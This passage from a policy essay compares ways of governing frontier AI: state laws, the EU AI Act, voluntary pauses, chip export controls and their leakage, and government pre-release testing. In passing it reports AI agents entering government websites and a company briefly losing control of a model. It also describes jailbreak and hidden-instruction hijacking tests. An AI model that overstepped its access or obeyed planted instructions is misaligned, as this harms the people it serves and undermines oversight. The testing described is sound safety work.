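Both laws mainly require disclosure. SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a release, and $1 million is a small sum for a company that spends billions on training. States have other tools, though. In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that set up state systems to certify AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Florida went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

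The main threat to this channel is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn worked out a compromise, but it collapsed in what Axios' *Tech policy bills to watch after recess* (2025) called a "messy fallout", and the Senate struck the moratorium 99 to 1. Republican leaders then tried and failed to add preemption to the defense bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The White House sent Congress a legislative blueprint in March 2026. By August no federal framework had got out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

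The FRONTIER Act has a preemption clause too. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate the use of AI and protect children, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, presents this as an answer to criticism of the June draft.

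State laws have probably improved the advocates' position in Washington. Companies that dislike complying with many sets of rules have a reason to accept one federal set. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsors promised to avoid a patchwork of state regulations. The bill also takes its definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word from SB 53. Other members have also tried to use preemption to their advantage. Blackburn reframed her children's online safety bill to suit the administration's wish for preemption, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*.

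Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Rijo (2026) concluded in *Democrats win Congress* that the result had upended Republican plans to preempt state AI laws, which remain in place for now.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American thresholds. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

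The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that put a model on that market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

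The EU AI Act covers American companies that sell in Europe, so the EU has had more formal power than the Bureau of Industry and Security over how OpenAI or Anthropic manages its models. But a developer that keeps a model for its own research and doesn't offer it in Europe is much harder to regulate, and some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened during internal testing. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record to judge.

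### What companies did voluntarily

Companies can act faster than legislatures. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and promised to give outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day to match the commitment. Two weeks later OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after its agents got into government websites. On 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with President Trump that committed participating companies to internal controls, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. In June, Trump's Executive Order 14409 had already set up voluntary government reviews of new models.

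Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. No security agency or American law could have made the company do this. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's pause doesn't slow its competitors, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

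AI companies that hold back together risk antitrust suits. In September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally coordinated a slowdown. The Defense Production Act's antitrust protection might shield companies from such suits, but the government hasn't used it for this purpose.

Companies that restrain themselves may still resist strong laws. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau and colleagues, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated that month. The bill would have required the Commerce Department to ask a court before blocking a dangerous model. It would also have preempted California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

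That month the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards. Its consumer-protection powers were among those the Institute for Law & AI had listed in 2024. A Republican-led commission was now using them, which suggests that they had been politically possible to use, at least once there were incidents to investigate.

### How the channels compare

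The table includes the chip controls for comparison.

| Channel | Power over AI developers | Support | Binding since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Limits foreign developers' access to chips; no general power over training in the US | Both parties in Congress; the White House less consistently from 2025 | October 2022 |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency suspension; fines of $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an order | Three sponsors from each party; no floor vote | Not law |
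| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports; fines up to $1 million per violation | State legislature and governor; Anthropic | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, faster reports; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | State legislature and governor | Due January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports; fines up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal from the market | European Parliament and member states | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
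| Voluntary restraint | None | Some leading companies; the White House | Never |

These channels are poor substitutes for one another. SB 53 was no use to an advocate who mainly feared a Chinese military lead in AI, and neither California nor Brussels could have kept Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centres. The scarcity claim is correct for that purpose. But many safety advocates feared that American companies would lose control of their own models. Export controls didn't address that fear, because they didn't give the government authority over how those companies developed their models.

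### Whether the alternatives came too late

Defenders can reply that nobody could have chosen SB 53 or the EU AI Act in 2019, because neither existed. They are right about the dates of the laws themselves. When the chip rules were issued in October 2022, no government had binding rules for frontier models, and an advocate who wanted something enforceable that year had few options besides export controls.

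The reply is weaker on where advocates could have worked. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, three months after CSET published Khan's brief on chips and eighteen months before the chip rules. The proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. By that August, the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, was asking lawmakers to include them, and the final law did. It was also not hard to see in 2019 that the EU and California could regulate Silicon Valley. The EU's data protection law had applied since May 2018, and California passed its own privacy law a month after that.

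California's legislature passed a stricter AI safety bill than SB 53 in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. An advocate choosing between state and national-security work that year couldn't have known that SB 53 would succeed, but could easily see that state legislators were interested.

The reply therefore works well for the decision to found CSET, fairly well for the chip work of 2021 and 2022, and badly for anyone who still treated the security channels as the only option in 2024. The value of what advocates gave up elsewhere, C in the earlier comparison, was modest at first and then grew. Some of the people involved couldn't have moved easily, since a former intelligence official is more useful in Washington than in Brussels, but funders could easily have redirected grant money.

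Even the claim about Congress may need revising in 2027. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. A safety bill would also need either a two-thirds majority in both chambers or the signature of a president who called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September.

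## Export controls on AI chips

Chip controls have been in force longer than any other security measure aimed at AI, and there is now a fair amount of data on their effects. Chinese developers have much less compute than they want, in large part because of the controls. There is less evidence on whether this makes AI safer.

### How BIS measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives every type of good it controls a classification number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, a chip's classification under 3A090 depends on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the current version of this test a year after the first controls.

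TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, adjusted for precision. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and the formula counts those steps:

**TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)**

The 2 is there because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Chipmakers count both when they advertise a chip's speed, so in practice TPP is the advertised number of trillions of operations per second times the number of bits. If a chip can work at several precisions, the highest result counts. Some advertised speeds assume the chip can skip many zeros, but exporters have to use the lower speed without that shortcut.

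The version of Nvidia's H100 for large servers performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is about 989 × 16 = 15,824. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives practically the same TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives a similar figure, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory. The H20 is a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China.

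Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A limit on it covers small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful machine. The processor in all three chips has an area of 814 square millimetres.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
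| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

A data-centre chip falls in the stricter part of 3A090 if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The H100 and H200 far exceed these thresholds. The less strict part covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 to 5.92. The H20's TPP is 32 points too low for the first range, and its density is 0.3 points too low for the second.

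TPP doesn't account for memory, though. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but moves data to and from memory faster, and memory speed often limits how fast a trained model can answer questions. So the H20 runs large models well even though it is poor for training them.

### When an exporter needs a licence

Exporting an H200 to China requires a licence, as does exporting one to any other country under a US arms embargo or to some countries that BIS watches for other reasons, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Selling one to a company in Texas doesn't require a licence because the sale isn't an export. If the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent company is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, the exporter needs a licence wherever the chip is exported. BIS can also write to a chipmaker and require a licence for a chip below the thresholds, as it did for the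 H20 in April 2025.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell H200 chips to China under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is still subject to the presumption of denial.

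An exporter must meet nine conditions to get case-by-case review. These include certifying that the sale won't delay any American customer's order and that the buyer isn't a military user. The total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips sent to China can't exceed half the total for chips of the same product received by American customers. The exporter must also list customers in China and seven other places who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. None of the conditions concerns what a model trained on the chips can do or how its developer will test it.

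Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They doubted that anyone could verify all this, because a buyer can move chips once they are inside China. Chris McGuire, who had worked on the original controls, thought no policy could both permit such sales and protect national security.

Case-by-case review also gives political appointees a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

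### The H20 and H200 reversals

The second Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. According to Khawam, David Sacks argued that the United States would keep some leverage if Chinese AI ran on American chips, whereas a ban would hand the market to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. It cited security, but Khawam thinks it more likely wanted to protect its own chip industry and hold out for something better.

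In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The US Treasury would collect a 25% tariff, because the chips would pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

BIS then approved the sale of 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, out of more than 3.4 million that companies applied to send from December 2025 through May 2026. These figures come from licensing data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Khawam had calculated in March that the 50% cap would allow China nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military, accounted for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%.

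Kessler told Congress in July that only a very small quantity of these chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). China was now issuing its own import licences, and each company had to keep most of its American allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

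On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China and had no current plans to resume. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter ending 25 October, and about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't let them in. At roughly $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips, so either the Hong Kong figure is too high or Nvidia hasn't yet counted most of those chips as sold.

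For much of 2026, Chinese officials did more than American ones to keep H200s out of China. This makes it harder to credit US policy with the shortage. It also counts against Sacks's theory, because Beijing kept favouring its own chipmakers when it could have had American chips.

The reversals also matter for the argument from policy leverage because the legal authority that advocates valued in export controls belongs to the executive branch, which can relax a control as easily as impose one. The H200 went from a presumption of denial to 879,000 approvals in about six months without Congress changing the law. Bills to give Congress more say, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, had not become law.

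### How chips get around the controls

Smuggling gets the most attention and is the hardest route to measure. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* noted that even the highest estimates typically involved tens of thousands of chips. Those estimates now look low, because the Justice Department has since announced a $2.5 billion smuggling case, described in AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, that would be the largest export-control violation in American history. If a chip and its share of a server cost about $35,000, that case alone involved around 70,000 chips.

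BIS has few staff and little money for catching smugglers. In 2024 the bureau had fewer than 600 employees, only some of them in enforcement, and a budget of $191 million that also had to pay for licensing. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, less than a tenth of the sum involved in that smuggling case.

A buyer can also hide behind a front company. TSMC made about 3 million chip dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for a Chinese firm that was secretly acting for Huawei. RAND blames a lack of basic due diligence at TSMC and estimates that the dies have about as much computing power as a million H100s. The dies were about four years behind the best American technology, but their combined computing power was far more than anyone then thought smugglers had moved.

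Chip sales to Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries are legally ambiguous more than they are secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for these sales since November 2023, but many exporters became unsure whether the requirement still applied after BIS said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS took a year to clarify that it did, in guidance covered by Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A separate rule extended trade restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS (2025) suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extended the suspension.

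Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. A company in Beijing can train a model over the internet on H100s in Malaysia without any chip entering China. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw a gap in BIS's authority over such rentals, since its rules were developed around goods that cross borders. The House passed a bill to close the gap. Rented foreign capacity was about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post.

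| Route | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Tens of thousands of chips as of 2025; $2.5 billion in one later case | RAND; AEI |
| Dies TSMC made for Huawei's front company | About 1 million H100-equivalents | RAND |
| Renting abroad | About 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 | ServerNews |
| Licensed sales of the H200 and similar chips | 879,000 approved, far fewer delivered | AsiaOne |

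These estimates come from different years and methods, so adding them up would be a mistake. But they suggest that most of the leakage would have continued even if every smuggler had been caught.

### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

BIS acted against renting in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid a scandal over his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Chinese company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) refers to reports that Megaspeed had made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China.

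The rule deals with the gap in BIS's authority by regulating exports of the chips instead of their rental. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in, or owned from, China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the limit is low enough to catch any serious training run at a single site. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, which should stop a company from splitting a run among them.

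Centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company with an American headquarters. Chip factories also have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unfamiliar designer isn't restricted, which is roughly the check that failed at TSMC.

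The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS doesn't usually announce that someone else wrote its rules, and the wording suggests that it wanted to distance itself from this one.

In the passage Johnson quotes, the stated aim is to make it harder for companies in "countries of concern" to train advanced models. Toner thought this aim made the most sense, but it had lost favor while the White House focused on market share. An advocate could reasonably welcome the text, but it took a scandal at Nvidia to bring the policy back.

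### How much compute China has

The most detailed recent evidence on a single site comes from the research group Epoch AI. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. Nobody outside Huawei knows how many chips the campus contains, so Cottier and Bye estimated the number from the buildings' roofs.

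Cottier and Bye bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on each building. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing a building can hold. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour helped show which were running. Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside, and estimated that the three working buildings held about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

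Horinger's three buildings have about 7% as much compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If the Colossus figure is exact, the interval is about 3% to 12%, so Horinger is much smaller even at the top of the range. But comparing two sites doesn't show how much compute each country has, and at least two other Chinese sites may match Horinger.

Production is a better guide to the national picture. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 6 million. Huawei's newest chips each have about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so the total computing power of Huawei's output is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, mainly because export controls keep the best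 lithography machines out of China and Chinese replacements probably won't be ready before then.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, or 1% to 2% of American output. Epoch AI's numbers imply about 214,000, roughly 1.3 to 3.5 times as many, but on either estimate Huawei makes only a small fraction of what American companies do.

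Some of that gap would exist without the controls because Chinese labs have less money, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the applications for 3.4 million chips in six months are good evidence that Chinese demand far exceeded supply, even allowing for some companies asking for more than they needed. Huawei's total output for 2026 is equivalent to perhaps 750,000 H100s.

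After a classified briefing in April, the chairmen of the House intelligence and foreign affairs committees also concluded that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Both men already supported tighter controls, so their statement adds little to the public estimates.

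Chinese developers are adapting to the controls. By August, according to James, Chinese-made chips were coming to dominate the Chinese market. These chips are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones, because running a model is easier to spread over weaker chips. Using them this way still helps with training indirectly, because it frees Nvidia chips for other work.

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China level with a group of G7 and allied countries on models, but far behind on chips. The chip shortage may take time to affect models. Chinese labs also rent foreign compute and learn from American work, including by distillation (training a model on another model's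 answers).

### Whether less compute in China makes AI safer

Most defenders of the controls write about winning the competition over AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always aimed more at advanced AI than at semiconductors, because training advanced AI takes so many chips. In an essay about where that competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic calls for tighter controls on compute and action against distillation so that democracies can lock in a lead. It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster. An advocate who agrees with all of this still needs a further argument that an American lead would make the world safer.

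One argument for export controls is that compute is expensive and hard to hide, so if it stays scarce, fewer developers can build the most dangerous systems and governments have fewer developers to deal with. The controls don't seem to have excluded Chinese developers, some of whom are close to the frontier. Without the controls, more Chinese developers might be that close, or they might have reached the frontier.

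CNAS (2026) found that the world's chip factories couldn't keep up with demand, so a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China will probably go to another buyer, often an American AI company. The January rule also requires exporters to put American orders first. In a sold-out market, the controls shift AI compute from Chinese developers to American ones more than they reduce the world's total. That helps if the main fear is a Chinese lead, but it may be slightly worse than having no controls if the main fear is that an American company will lose control of its own model, as OpenAI briefly did in the summer of 2026.

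Amodei argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety. If the lead were only several months, spending six would use up most or all of it. But a lead over China doesn't remove Anthropic's most immediate reason to hurry, because its closest competitors are OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's delay to its next big training run shows that a company can spend time on safety, but it is hard to tell whether the chip controls contributed to the delay.

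The case for monitoring is better. A government could more easily verify an agreement on AI, or just find out who was training what, if the necessary chips were in a few enormous buildings. Cottier and Bye's work on Horinger is encouraging because they learned a good deal about a secretive site from commercial photographs, though they couldn't see which models were running inside.

Rented computing could fill that gap, because the owner of a data centre knows its customers and can cut them off. For this reason, Silicon Ranch proposed letting Chinese companies rent under some monitoring. The more strictly BIS applies the November rule, the less the rule may help with monitoring. If BIS grants licences with reporting conditions, it will learn a lot about what Chinese developers are doing abroad. If it mostly refuses, those developers will do more of their work on Huawei chips in places like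 Horinger, where no American company can monitor them.

The usual objection is that controls push China to make its own chips, which would end the leverage. This looks overstated in the short run, but the objection gets stronger after 2030. Beijing wants independence from American chips, and Huawei's customers are learning to use its products, but the factories can't yet make enough of them. The controls on lithography machines are much of the reason, which partly vindicates Khan's original emphasis on the machines.

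The effect on racing is harder to assess. A Chinese lab that is short of chips might decide it can't catch up and slow down, or it might skimp on safety tests to save compute for training. Khawam reports that Alibaba's top AI scientist gave at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years, which suggests little confidence about winning a race. But American politicians who defend the controls talk about an "AI Arms Race", which is unlikely to encourage American companies to slow down.

 

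Progress in algorithms may weaken the controls more than Chinese-made chips do, because it lets developers build equally capable models with less compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. If Horinger's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, a common rule of thumb, the site could perform that many operations in about five weeks.

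Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to match a given model, so a developer short of chips can still match it later. The faster algorithms improve, the shorter the delay. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed falls by a factor of five every year. A developer with one twenty-fifth of the leader's compute could then match today's best model in two years, since 5 × 5 = 25. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 25 every year, it would take one year.

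This assumes that the developer who is behind also gets the better algorithms. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lab without enough chips can run fewer experiments and will probably discover less. It can still copy what others have published or leaked. The controls are therefore better at keeping Chinese developers from taking the lead than at keeping them from following a few months behind. That matters much more to an advocate who thinks the danger lies in who gets to a very powerful system first than to one who thinks it lies in how many developers eventually have such a system.

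## Government testing of AI models

Export controls mostly limit what foreign companies can buy. Government testing deals with the models that American companies build, so it comes closer to what advocates who feared loss of control wanted. But no federal law has ever generally required American developers to submit their models for testing before release. The closest requirement, which lasted just under fifteen months, was that the largest developers report the results of their own tests.

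### The reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Under the Defense Production Act, it required developers to report to the Commerce Department on how they trained, protected and tested models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those clusters too.

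The order counted a model as potentially dangerous if it could help people make biological weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, or if it could escape human control through deception. So the government asked about loss of control from the start, but it had to rely on what the companies told it. The reporting duty didn't let officials run their own tests or delay a release.

The rest of the order was much broader. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* opens by warning of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weaker competition before it mentions national security. Hyperdimensional blamed this kind of breadth for turning Republicans against AI safety. The reporting duty was one of the narrower parts, but it ended with the rest when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back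 in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it. A final rule would probably have taken longer to undo.

### An institute built on voluntary agreements

The Commerce Department's testing office survived. The department had announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary standards and doesn't regulate companies. Safety advocates were directly involved in the institute's work. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback, became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

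That August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements didn't cover all the leading developers and didn't provide for the public to see how the government tested the models.

Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave the institute a larger role but, again, no power to compel developers. It made the institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing and told it to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or carry out harmful actions on its own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects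 government networks, would run classified tests of cyber capabilities. The Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological risks. If a model could do serious harm, the institute was to give its developer the findings and recommend precautions.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept working with the companies but renegotiated their agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions. By June 2026 it had also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says the arrangement is useful to the company because government experts know things about national security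 risks that the company doesn't.

The second new name came from a White House campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The campaign is easy to mock. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter for saying "AI" during a telecommunications failure that had grounded every flight in the country.

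According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American and foreign systems, and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. It also has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The centre may find it awkward to publish bad news about American models while it has to promote American AI abroad.

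### How a pre-release test runs

A test begins when the developer gives the government access to the model, usually through an online service like the one its business customers use. What the testers can do depends on which safeguards the developer switches off. Commercial models are trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters block others.

In the summer of 2026, CAISI tested the capabilities of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models using versions without the outer filters, which were not available to the public. It wanted to know the most the models could do, and a refusal reveals little about whether a model could have done the task. But CAISI left the trained refusals in place. Someone who stole the weights could remove those too, so the scores may understate what a thief could do with the models.

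The testers usually measure three things:

- **Capability.** The model attempts a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer system, and testers compare its score with those of earlier models.
- **Safeguards.** Testers put the filters back, make harmful requests and count how often the model complies. They try again with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around the refusals.
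- **Resistance to hijacking.** An AI agent that reads someone's email may come across a message with hidden instructions from an attacker. Testers count how often the agent follows them.

The developer sees the results and can act on them. CyberScoop reported that NIST's work with OpenAI uncovered two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the company's products. OpenAI said an attacker could have used them to take over computer systems its ChatGPT agent could access, and that it fixed them within one business day. This is probably the best public evidence that the testing has made a product safer. It also shows why companies cooperate, since OpenAI received expert security work for free.

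Other agencies may see the results too, but the public sees only what the centre publishes. None of the testers can stop a model's release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and set national standards.

### What the published tests found

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

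CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose them before seeing the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. Two were not public, so developers were less likely to have trained their models on the answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on seven of the nine benchmarks.

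| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (non-public) | Translating software | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |

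To combine such different scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))**

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving any task by ten.

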